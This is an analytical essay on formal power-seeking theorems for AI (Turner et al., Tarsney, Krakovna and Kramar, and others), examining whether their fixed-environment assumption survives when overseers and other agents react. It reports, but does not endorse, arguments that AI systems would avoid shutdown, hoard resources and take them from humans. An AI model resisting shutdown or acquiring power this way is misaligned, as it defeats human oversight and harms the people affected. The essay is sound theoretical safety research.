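# The fixed-environment assumption in formal power-seeking theorems for AI

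## What the theorems claim and the ideas needed to read them

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what goal-directed agents tend to do when nobody knows their goals. Roughly, for most goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding shutdown, which closes off nearly all of them. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI use these results to support an older, informal argument that a capable AI would gather resources and resist shutdown almost regardless of what its designers built it to do.

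The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They concern one agent in a world whose rules never change. A deployed AI lives among other AI systems and people who can watch it, bargain with it, restrict it or unplug it. The theorems treat whatever these others do as part of the fixed rules, not as decisions. They are nonetheless used to predict how an AI will behave among others, and it is not obvious that the proof still applies there. For example, Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), builds partly on the theorems and predicts that AIs with badly specified objectives will compete with humans for resources and take them.

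### One agent: the Markov decision process

The theorems use a standard model called a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For example, suppose a robot can be in one of four states, called Start, Off, Lab, and Yard. It begins in Start, where one action leads to Off and another leads to Lab. Off is terminal, so every action there leads back to Off. From Lab the robot can stay or move to Yard, and from Yard it can stay or move back to Lab. Every transition in this example is certain, though MDPs also allow for chance.

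A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal in the theorems. Suppose the rewards are 0 for Start, 0.5 for Off, 0.2 for Lab and 0.9 for Yard. At each time step, the robot receives the reward for the state it occupies, but later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and the optimal value of a state is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from there.

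With γ at 0.9, collecting a reward r at every step forever is worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r, so Off is worth 5 and Yard is worth 9. From Lab, the robot's best choice is to collect the 0.2 reward there and move to Yard, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3. At Start, the Lab action is therefore worth 0.9 × 8.3 = 7.47, and the Off action is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Under the optimal policy, the robot goes to Lab, then to Yard, and stays there.

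This is no surprise, since the assigned rewards favour Yard. The theorems are general because they ignore which state has which reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to four states in 24 ways, and the set of all these arrangements is the orbit of the reward function. The Lab action is optimal in 16 of them and the Off action in 8. Off is optimal only when it has the largest of the three rewards outside Start, which is true in a third of the arrangements. In the others, the robot can settle in a state with a higher reward.

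A power-seeking theorem generalises that count. Suppose one action opens up a part of the environment that contains, after some relabelling of states, a copy of everything another action opens up. Then, under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many members of any reward function's orbit favour the first action as favour the second. In this sense, "most goals" favour keeping options open. This is a count of arrangements, so predicting which goal a real training process will produce would need further argument.

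Turner and colleagues also define a quantity they call POWER, to capture the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over many reward functions R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the optimal value of state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random draw, spread evenly between 0 and 1, then Off has POWER 1/2, the average of a single draw. Lab has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, because from Lab the robot can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward. An action counts as power-seeking when it leads to states with higher POWER than the alternative does. Such an action is not always optimal for more goals than the alternative. Turner and colleagues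 construct a small environment in which one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the lower-POWER action is optimal twice as often.

### Two agents: a game

A game has at least two agents, each with its own actions and payoffs. Suppose an AI shares a pool of computers with the pool's owner. The AI can take every machine within reach or keep to its share, and the owner can leave access open or restrict it. Both choose at the same time. The payoffs are made up, and each cell lists the AI's first and the owner's second.

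| | Owner leaves access open | Owner restricts access |
|---|---|---|
| **AI takes everything** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **AI keeps to its share** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |

An agent's best response is the policy that does best for it, given the other agents' policies. The AI's best response is to take everything, whether the owner leaves access open (the AI gets 4 rather than 3) or restricts it (1 rather than 0). The owner's best response is to restrict access if the AI takes everything and to leave it open if the AI keeps to its share. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the rest. The game's only Nash equilibrium is the top right cell, where the AI takes everything and the owner restricts access.

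An analyst who has only ever seen the owner leave access open might write that into a transition function as a fact about the world. The resulting MDP would assign taking everything a value of 4. But the owner leaves access open only while expecting the AI to keep to its share, so an AI that takes everything should expect a payoff of 1. In this table, the owner's reaction removes most of the gain, but the AI still takes everything. With other payoffs or a different order of moves, the reaction could change the AI's choice too. Pointing out that other agents exist is therefore not enough to refute a power-seeking theorem.

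In an MDP, the transition function, reward function and discount rate determine which policies are optimal, and there is always at least one. In a game, a policy is optimal only relative to particular policies of the other agents, which depend on what those agents want and expect. Optimal value therefore also depends on the other agents' policies, and so does POWER, which is an average of optimal values.

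Folding in turns a game back into an MDP by holding the other agents' policies fixed and treating them as part of the transition function. Turner and colleagues do this, without using the term, when they apply their results to the video game Pac-Man. The ghosts that hunt the player are part of the game's dynamics, which stay fixed while the reward function varies. This is reasonable for the ghosts because their programs take no account of what the player is trying to achieve, but people do take account of an agent's goals, at least when they can find out what those goals are.

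### The informal argument and its rivals

The theorems formalise an idea from Omohundro (2007). *The Basic AI Drives* claims that advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. It can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that even though survival isn't part of its stated goal.

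Omohundro's argument does include other agents. In a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes adversaries who find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, which pushes the agent towards rationality. He also credits Carl Shulman with the point that an agent in a conflict might deliberately give itself a taste for retribution, and let its opponent see this, as a deterrent. In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he says that systems will want to take what others own "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", and will want to move first so that others cannot. He ends by recommending laws and enforcement for AI modelled on those that restrain human sociopaths. He does not explain which of these methods an agent would choose, although trade and murder are very different predictions and the choice depends largely on what the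 other party can do about it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Quoted alone, the thesis leaves out Bostrom's qualifications about rivals. His strongest claim, that an extremely wide range of goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, is about a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no significant intelligent rivals or opposition. Agents competing with others of similar power may find that extra resources aren't worth acquiring. For a superintelligence unsure whether it has powerful rivals, the instrumental reasons are "complicated by strategic considerations in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

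Bostrom makes a similar concession about the standard result that information never has negative value, which assumes, among other things, that other agents cannot inspect the agent's internal workings. An agent whose goals are visible might do better to adopt a new final goal of honouring its commitments, because potential partners would then make deals with it.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it, the drives are less threatening than the analysis of very powerful AIs implies. A lower chance of winning also weakens the motive to fight, since cooperation may offer more. But *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would want to stop humans from building competitors,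 and that this deadline, which it does not control, might force it to act early. So even in informal arguments, adding other agents does not shift the prediction in a single direction.

### What Turner and colleagues say about other agents

In their discussion section, Turner and colleagues imagine designers who try to deactivate a misbehaving agent, and conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent this "if physically possible". The MDP does not include these designers. It represents shutdown as a terminal state, and nobody in the model decides when to bring it about. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that an agent with γ close to 1, which values later rewards nearly as much as present ones, will usually do best by amassing resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

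They label this an extrapolation, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that they do not argue for it at length. A few paragraphs later they concede that they have no formal account yet of whether an agent that seeks POWER will usually leave others with less, or of when and why it would. They point instead to earlier work on two-player games between an agent and a human, which used a different measure, empowerment, that tracks how much influence someone's actions have on what they later observe. An agent built to minimise the human's empowerment behaved adversarially, and agents built to maximise it were helpful. Those experiments show that disempowerment is bad for the human, but not that an agent pursuing some unrelated goal would cause it.

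Turner's dissertation appeals to scarcity to link power-seeking to conflict between agents: "There are only so many resources to go around." That is a sensible reason to expect conflict over resources such as electricity or computer chips. But POWER measures the ability to reach valued states, and one agent can gain that ability without reducing another's. Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which defines power in a similar spirit, gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't defer, but leaves to future research the formal question of when disempowering others is a convergent goal. Tarsney adds that the convergence result may predict relatively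 little in a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for near-absolute power and seeking it carries great risks.

Someone who wants to know whether a particular theorem applies to a particular AI among others can work through these checks in order:

1. Find where the proof needs a fixed environment, meaning one whose transition function does not depend on the agent's policy, goal or set of available actions.
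2. Write the other agents into the model, and see whether folding them in still gives an MDP that fits the theorem.
3. Ask whether those agents respond to what the AI could do, as well as to what it has done. This calls for evidence from practice, and for a measure of power that treats the others as players.
4. Ask whether the AI can commit itself in advance. In the table above, an AI that could bind itself to its share, and let the owner see this before choosing, would get 3 instead of 1.
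5. Judge whether the gap in ability between the AI and everyone else is so large that their responses stop mattering and they become background again.
6. Check the theorem's remaining assumptions, such as optimal behaviour and the equal counting of goals, which can fail even for an agent that really is alone.

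## Finding where the proofs need a fixed environment

The power-seeking theorems build on the idea that an agent with more options can't do worse than it would with fewer. This is true in an MDP, but the second of the proof's three steps holds only if nobody reacts to the extra options.

### Why extra options never hurt in an MDP

We can enlarge any MDP by giving the agent extra actions. The states, rewards and discount rate stay the same, as do the transition probabilities for the old actions.

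1. Any policy for the old MDP is also a policy for the new one, because every action it uses is still available.
2. In the new MDP that policy visits the same states with the same probabilities, so it collects the same rewards and has the same value.
3. The optimal value is a maximum over policies. The new maximum runs over all the old policies, with the same results as before, plus some new ones. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller.

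So the optimal value of every state is at least as high as before. This is a routine result. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) proves it in one line, as half of its argument that adding actions that only randomise over existing ones does not change the optimal value.

The words "with the same results" assume a fixed environment. This assumption holds in an MDP because the transition function has only two inputs, the current state and the chosen action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, writes this as T : S × A → Δ(S), where Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. The agent's other available actions, its reward function, and what its policy would do in other states are not inputs. The monograph also represents an MDP as a game tree in which the agent's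 moves alternate with moves by chance. Any people in such a tree are part of chance, and the probabilities of their actions don't depend on which policy the agent picks.

The robot from the previous section shows how step 2 can fail. Its best plan from Start is to go to the Lab and then settle in the Yard, which is worth 7.47. Suppose it learns a shortcut from Start straight to the Yard. If nothing else changes, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the optimal value goes up. But suppose the Yard has an owner who locks it to any robot that knows the shortcut. If the robot follows its old plan, it now gets stuck in the Lab, and the plan is worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Its best option is to switch off, which is worth 4.5. Learning the shortcut has lowered the robot's optimal value by almost 3, even if it never meant to use it.

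This depends on what the owner reacts to. An owner who locks up only after the robot has used the shortcut is responding to the robot's actions. An MDP can represent that if the state records whether the robot has used the shortcut. The robot can then avoid the shortcut and still get 7.47, so the extra option does no harm. An owner who locks up as soon as the robot can use the shortcut is responding to the robot's options, and this breaks step 2.

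### Working out the robot's POWER

In the previous section, the robot's POWER was 1/2 at Off and 2/3 at the Lab. Turner and colleagues calculate POWER from visit distributions. A policy's visit distribution counts how often it visits each state, with a visit t steps away counting as γ^t. With γ at 0.9, a robot that starts in the Lab has these to choose from:

- If it stays, it makes 10 discounted visits to the Lab.
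- If it moves to the Yard and stays there, it makes 1 visit to the Lab and 9 to the Yard.
- If it goes back and forth, it makes about 5.3 visits to the Lab and 4.7 to the Yard.

A policy's value is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward, and the optimal value is the largest such sum. Going back and forth is never strictly best, because the robot could stay in whichever place has the higher reward. A visit distribution that is never strictly best for any reward function is "dominated", and the proofs can ignore it.

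To calculate POWER at the Lab, we subtract the reward for the robot's current visit from its total discounted reward and multiply the result by (1 − 0.9)/0.9 = 1/9. Staying then scores R(Lab) and moving scores R(Yard), so the robot gets the larger of the two. As before, the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the larger is below x with probability x². Its average, and therefore the POWER at the Lab, is 2/3.

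The paper's example also has a state whose POWER falls between those of Off and the Lab. It is like the Lab, except that the robot can't stay in the Yard and must return on the next step. A robot that prefers the Yard can therefore be there only every other step. The state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

In all of these averages, only the rewards vary. The visit distributions come from the transition function and are the same for every reward function. The definition of POWER therefore already assumes that the environment responds to the agent in the same way whatever its reward function is. Suppose instead that the Yard's owner knows the robot's reward function and responds to it by locking the Yard to any robot that would get a higher reward there than in the Lab. A robot in the Lab now gets R(Lab) whichever reward is higher, so the average falls to 1/2, and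 by this measure being in the Lab is no better than being off.

### From one example to most goals

To compare two states without knowing the goal, Turner and colleagues ask whether the visit distributions of one contain a copy of those of the other. The first state contains a copy of the second if some relabelling, which swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, turns every visit distribution of the second into one that the first also has. For example, Off has only one visit distribution, ten visits to Off. Swapping the labels of Off and Lab turns this into ten visits to the Lab, which the robot can achieve from the Lab, so the Lab contains a copy of Off. The Lab also has other visit distributions, since the robot can move to the Yard.

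"Most" again refers to a count within every orbit. The members on one side must be at least as numerous as those on the other, so an even split is enough. Orbits can also contain probability distributions over reward functions, for an analyst who is unsure what the agent wants, and the results cover that case too. The main ones are these:

- Proposition 6.6 compares states. If the visit distributions of state s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones of state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate.
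- Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, at a state s. Suppose that what the agent can do after a contains a copy of what it can do after a′. If the agent can't get back to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions at s (or an action with identical effects), then a is also at least as likely to be optimal, for most distributions.
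- Theorem 6.13 is about agents that maximise average reward in the long run, which corresponds to γ = 1. It compares sets of long-run patterns, each giving the share of time the agent spends in each state. Suppose set D contains a copy of set D′, and the states in these two sets appear in no other non-dominated pattern. Then, for most distributions, ending up in D is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in D′.
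- Corollary 6.14 applies this to 1-cycles, which are states where the agent can stay for good. If the agent can reach at least two of them, then for most distributions it is at least as likely to be optimal to end up somewhere else as in any particular one.

Each result has an extra condition that rules out an even split in every orbit. Roughly, the richer side must have something left over that is strictly best for some goal.

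The corollary gives the prediction about shutdown. A terminal state is a 1-cycle with no way out, so an agent that ends up anywhere else must have avoided it completely. An agent can leave an ordinary 1-cycle, however. For example, a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room probably won't stay there, but it may well pass through.

Turner and colleagues say that the symmetries behind Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 are hard to satisfy, and that Theorem 6.13 applies more widely. They warn that even with Theorem 6.13, irregular randomness in the environment can spoil the match between the two sets. People are an obvious source of such randomness.

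### The swap changes rewards and leaves transitions alone

The proofs count goals by pairing them off. Suppose the rewards are 0 for Start, 0.9 for Off, 0.2 for the Lab and 0.5 for the Yard, so that the robot does better at Off than at the Lab. Now swap the rewards of Off and the Lab. Because the Lab contains a copy of Off, the optimal values must satisfy

V*(Lab, swapped) ≥ V*(Off, original) > V*(Lab, original) ≥ V*(Off, swapped)

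In numbers, this is 9 ≥ 9 > 4.7 ≥ 2. The first inequality holds because anything the robot could get at Off under the original rewards, it can get at the Lab under the swapped ones. The last holds because anything it could get at Off under the swapped rewards, it can get at the Lab under the original ones. In both cases, adding options can't lower the maximum. So every goal that favours Off has a partner that favours the Lab, and no two goals share a partner, because swapping back recovers the original. At least as many goals therefore favour the Lab as favour Off.

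All of this assumes that the robot has the same visit distributions before and after the swap, which may not be true if the environment responds to goals. Another swap that normally works in the robot's world is between Off and the Yard. It turns the rewards above into those of the previous section, where going to the Lab is worth 7.47 and switching off is worth 4.5. These two swaps give every goal that favours Off two partners, which is why the split over the 24 arrangements was 16 to 8. But if the owner again locks the Yard to robots that prefer it to the Lab, then after the swap the robot wants the Yard most and can't get in. Going to the Lab is then worth 1.8, so the robot still switches off. Over all 24 arrangements, the split becomes 12 to 12.

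A harsher owner can reverse this result. Suppose that if a robot prefers either the Lab or the Yard to Off, the owner turns it away from both, leaving it at Start. Then switching off is optimal in 14 arrangements and heading for the Lab in 10. The theorems assume one transition function for all goals, whereas with either owner the transition function varies with the goal. So these cases aren't counterexamples to the theorems, but readers can't assume that the theorems' conclusion carries over to them.

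### What other theorems hold fixed

Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems extend this model. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents behave optimally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that an agent could have learned in training. The earlier *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) instead uses a model built around resources, and Tarsney uses decision trees. Each approach varies something different while holding something else fixed.

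| | What the proof varies | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Which states get which rewards | The transition function |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The resources an agent can use | How each region of the world changes after an action there |
| Tarsney | The range of results an agent can bring about, and its goals | The probabilities of chance events |
| Turner and Tadepalli | The settings of a decision-making procedure | The sets of outcomes under comparison and, in the examples, the task environment |
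| Krakovna and Kramar | Rewards in states the agent never saw in training | The transition function |

#### Resources in separate regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions. The agent has a pool of resources, and the resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. It scores the final state of each region and follows a strategy that gives the highest total. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, such as the one where people live. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for that region that produces resources and eventually replaces any it used, like building solar panels that generate as much energy as went into them. If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's optimal strategies, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region (Theorem 1). If those resources would also let the agent score higher elsewhere than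 it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region (Theorem 2). Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could change the agent's score.

The paper illustrates this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn an ordered bit (a 0 or a 1) to gain a unit of energy, and can use a unit to flip a bit elsewhere. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. If the other regions start with enough 0s to flip, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the region the agent doesn't care about.

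The argument rests on the claim that resources only add freedom of action, so that "they are never detrimental". An agent can leave extra resources unused and carry on as before, which is the options argument again. The model rules out more counterexamples to this claim than an MDP would, because the next state of a region depends only on its current state and the agent's action there. People in one region therefore can't respond to a stockpile that the agent is building or has already built in another, though an ordinary MDP would allow them to.

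Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their agent will trade with other agents only while trade brings in more than force would. They concede that the model covers other agents only if their agent can predict the results of its actions in regions that contain them. The model also requires that the other agents' behavior depend on nothing outside their own region, which poorly describes people who can see a rival arming itself in a neighboring region.

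#### Decision trees with preset odds

Tarsney uses no rewards or discounting. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and each branch at a chance event has a predetermined probability. Every strategy therefore yields a probability distribution over outcomes, called a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries.

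Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility and drawing its utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no region of possible utility functions, and have zero probability of making the agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney compares the power of positions in four ways, and for each one proves a proposition about an agent choosing between a more powerful position and a less powerful one.

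| Proposition | The more powerful position offers | The random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every lottery the other does, and some more | More likely than not to take it |
| 2 | Every lottery the other does, with room to improve on each in every direction | Certain to take it |
| 3 | The other's lotteries after some outcomes trade places, and some more | At least as likely to take it as not |
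| 4 | The other's lotteries after some outcomes trade places, with room to improve on each in every direction | More likely than not to take it |

Proposition 3 is weaker than it first looks. Suppose one option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The alternative lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 in the original lottery gives the first of these, and the alternative also offers the second, so it confers more power. But outcome 3 always has the same probability, so the agent's choice depends only on how it ranks outcomes 1 and 2. It takes the original if it prefers outcome 1 and the alternative if it prefers outcome 2, so a random agent is equally likely to take either. Many other pairs of positions can't be ranked in these ways at all.

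These comparisons use one tree for every utility function, so others can't respond to the agent's goals. Tarsney acknowledges this in the example of friends ordering pizza, who each have absolute power "given the actual dispositions of everyone else in the room". Tarsney also uses the options argument when applying Proposition 1 to survival. A dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. A living agent could supposedly get that lottery by doing nothing, so survival can only add to its range. Tarsney admits that this takes a little idealisation, but it takes more when other agents are around. People may treat an AI that is running but idle very differently from one they have deleted. They might spend money on guarding it, or hurry to build a rival. The living agent then can't get the dead one's lottery, so survival doesn't only add to its range.

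#### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli prove the most general of these results. They consider any procedure that takes settings, such as a utility function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n such rearrangements exist and never lead to the same setting twice, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings favouring B as favouring A.

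In the paper's example, Pac-Man can either die to a ghost or reach a cherry or an apple. If the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, he chooses the ghost. Swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's makes him choose that fruit, so n is 2, and in every orbit at least twice as many utility functions favour staying alive as favour dying. This kind of result doesn't require an optimal agent. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random is also more likely to pick a fruit than the ghost, whatever its settings. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

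The agent's competence also matters. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, far more final screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach whichever screen had the highest reward would usually leave the room. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't learn to leave under any of the reward rearrangements Turner and Tadepalli consider. They speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable because they can find more of the available outcomes.

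The theorem doesn't mention an environment. The procedure can be any function from settings to probabilities, including one that already accounts for other people's reactions. A fixed environment comes in when someone argues that a particular procedure is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argue this for games whose rules stay the same when the settings change, and they describe the question for reinforcement learning as one about training in "a fixed task environment". When the robot is alone in its world, two rearrangements take it from Off to the Lab, so n is 2. If the owner locks the Yard to robots that prefer it to the Lab, the swap between Off and the Yard stops working and n drops to 1. If the owner switches off every robot regardless of its preferences, no rearrangement works.

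This makes the theorem easier than Turner and colleagues' to extend to a world with other agents. If we can work out how those agents would react to each setting, we can include their reactions in the procedure and check whether it is still retargetable. That may take a lot of work, but the question is well defined.

#### Goals that look the same in training

Krakovna and Kramar apply this theorem to trained agents. An agent visits only some states during training, so many reward functions fit its training behaviour equally well. They assume the agent learns one of these at random. It then enters a new situation where one action shuts it down and it can't reach any state it saw in training.

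In their model, the shutdown state gives its reward only once, while Off in the robot example gives its reward at every step. A recurrent state is one the agent can keep returning to. If the agent values later rewards highly enough, its discounted number of visits to such a state is greater than 1. Shutdown can then be optimal only if its reward is higher than the recurrent state's, so swapping the two rewards makes shutdown suboptimal. With n recurrent states in reach there are n such swaps, so, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit training favour avoiding shutdown. That is two-thirds for two recurrent states and 90% for nine. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. That assumption would be a problem even if the agent were alone.

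The fixed environment is easier to defend here than in the other theorems, at least against the objection that people may respond to an agent's goals. The swaps involve only states outside training, so an agent with the original goal and one with the swapped goal behave identically during training. An overseer who judges them by that behaviour alone can't tell them apart or treat them differently, though one who could read goals from an agent's internal workings might.

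An overseer may instead respond to an agent's options. It may not know what the agent wants but can still see that it is very capable, and may restrict any agent that capable before it enters a new situation. The restriction applies to both agents equally, so the swaps still work. But a restricted agent can reach fewer recurrent states, which makes n smaller and the guarantee weaker. If it can reach none, the theorem implies nothing about whether it will avoid shutdown.

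## Writing other agents into the environment

An environment can contain other agents and still be fixed, as long as the analyst can include their behavior in its transition dynamics. This works for many kinds of agent, even ones that retaliate, but the resulting MDP often doesn't meet the theorems' conditions.

### Averaging over the other agent's actions

In a game with two agents, the next state depends on what both of them do. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that state s′ follows state s when the AI takes action a and the other agent takes action b. Folding in then has three steps:

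1. Fix the other agent's policy π(b | s), the probability that it takes action b in state s.
2. For each state and each action of the AI, average the joint transition probabilities over b: T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b).
3. If the AI's rewards depend on b, average them in the same way.

The new function T takes only a state and one of the AI's actions, so it is an ordinary transition function. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that the optimal policies of this MDP are exactly the AI's best responses to π. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, add that at least one of these best responses is deterministic.

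For example, suppose the robot from the earlier sections has to pass through a gate to get from the Lab to the Yard. The rewards are again 0 for Start, 0.5 for Off, 0.2 for the Lab and 0.9 for the Yard, with γ at 0.9. At every step the gate's owner either opens it or locks it. The robot always gets through an open gate. It gets through a locked one with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays in the Lab. If the owner opens the gate three-quarters of the time, the folded probability of reaching the Yard is

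T(Yard | Lab, go) = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8

For a robot that keeps trying until it gets through, the Lab is worth V = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × V), or about 8.15, compared with 8.3 without the gate. If the owner always locks the gate, the folded probability of getting through is 0.2 and the Lab is worth 6.5. Going to the Lab from Start is then worth 5.85, which is still more than the 4.5 for switching off. With either owner, the 24 arrangements of the rewards still split 16 to 8 in favour of the Lab.

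The two owners give two different MDPs, so any result about an MDP with other agents written into the environment assumes one particular policy for those agents.

Researchers who train game-playing systems routinely treat opponents as part of the environment. Policy Space Response Oracles, for example, builds a collection of policies by repeatedly adding a best response to the existing ones. To find each new policy, the method fixes the opponents' policies, absorbs them into the environment and solves the resulting MDP, as *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes.

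### Agents with memory

Unlike the gate's owner, most people pay attention to what the robot did earlier. We can still fold them into the environment by adding their memory to the state.

The standard example is tit-for-tat, a rule for playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did in the round before. To fold this player in, the state needs to record only the AI's own last move, because that determines what the tit-for-tat player does next. The MDP has two states, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* works out what an AI can get in it:

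| Policy against tit-for-tat | Value at γ = 0.6 | Value at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.5 | 15 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 9 |
| Alternate, starting with a defection | 7.8 | 13.9 |

The AI does best by always cooperating when its discount rate is above 2/3. It cooperates because it expects retaliation if it doesn't, and an ordinary MDP with one decision-maker predicts this behavior.

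The theorems therefore allow a world that reacts to the AI. An MDP can include people who punish, forgive, bargain or call the police, as long as they are responding to the AI's actions. The rule governing their responses must stay fixed, so that after the same history they treat the AI the same way, regardless of its policy, its goals or the actions it could have taken but didn't.

The same method works for any agent with a finite memory. Zhu and Lin consider opponents who remember the last K steps of a game. The state of the folded MDP is then the current state of the world plus a record of those K steps, and the AI never needs a longer memory than the opponent with the longest memory.

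But a reaction may not count as a deterrent in the theorems even when the MDP contains it. Grim trigger, for example, is a harsher rule that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so the four possible outcomes of a round can serve as the states. An AI facing grim trigger can settle into mutual cooperation, or it can defect once and then settle into either mutual defection or cooperating with a defector. With the usual payoffs, these three outcomes bring 3, 1 and 0 a round respectively, so a patient AI cooperates. A power-seeking theorem, however, covers every way of assigning the four payoffs to the four outcomes. Permanent cooperation is best in only 8 of the 24 assignments, because defecting gives the AI a choice of two lasting outcomes and cooperating gives it only one. In this count, punishment is just another state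 that some goals would favour, so a reaction weighs against an action only if it takes options away, as a lock or an off switch does.

### What folding does to the theorems' conditions

The state space grows exponentially with the number of steps remembered. Suppose the robot and the gate's owner each have two actions in each of the robot's four states. One step of history can then take 16 forms, and ten steps can take 16^10, or about a trillion. The theorems still apply in principle, because they hold for finite MDPs of any size. But applying them requires checking that one part of this MDP contains a relabelled copy of another, which nobody can do by inspection.

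A larger state space also changes which goals the theorems count. If the owner remembers whether the robot has ever forced the gate, the Lab becomes two states, one where the owner remembers the robot forcing the gate and one where the owner has no such memory. Every orbit now includes goals that reward being in the Lab only in the first of these states. Few designers would build an AI with such a goal, but the theorems give it the same weight as any other.

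In the extreme case, someone remembers everything the robot has done, so no state can occur twice. If the robot always has two actions while it is running, every running state leads into an endlessly branching tree of possible histories, and all these trees have the same shape. If each state's reward is also an independent draw from the same distribution, all running states have equal POWER, whether the robot owns one computer or a thousand. Turner and colleagues' theorems do not cover infinite trees, but the example shows how much POWER depends on what the state records. An analyst can avoid the problem by counting only goals that ignore other people's memories. The swaps then have to move all the remembered versions of a place together, and fewer swaps will work.

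Another problem is the irregular randomness that Turner and colleagues warn about, because very little of it is enough to make Theorem 6.13 inapplicable. For example, a cleaner could replace the gate's owner. Whenever the robot tries to stay in the Lab or the Yard, there is a 10% chance that the cleaner moves it to the other one, though it can come straight back. Nobody moves it when it is off. The cleaner's behaviour doesn't depend on what the robot wants, so this is a fixed environment. But the robot can now spend at most 10/11 of its time in the place it prefers and must spend the rest in the other. Off is the only state where it can stay for good. No relabelling turns "always in one state" into "10/11 here and 1/11 there", so the theorem no longer applies.

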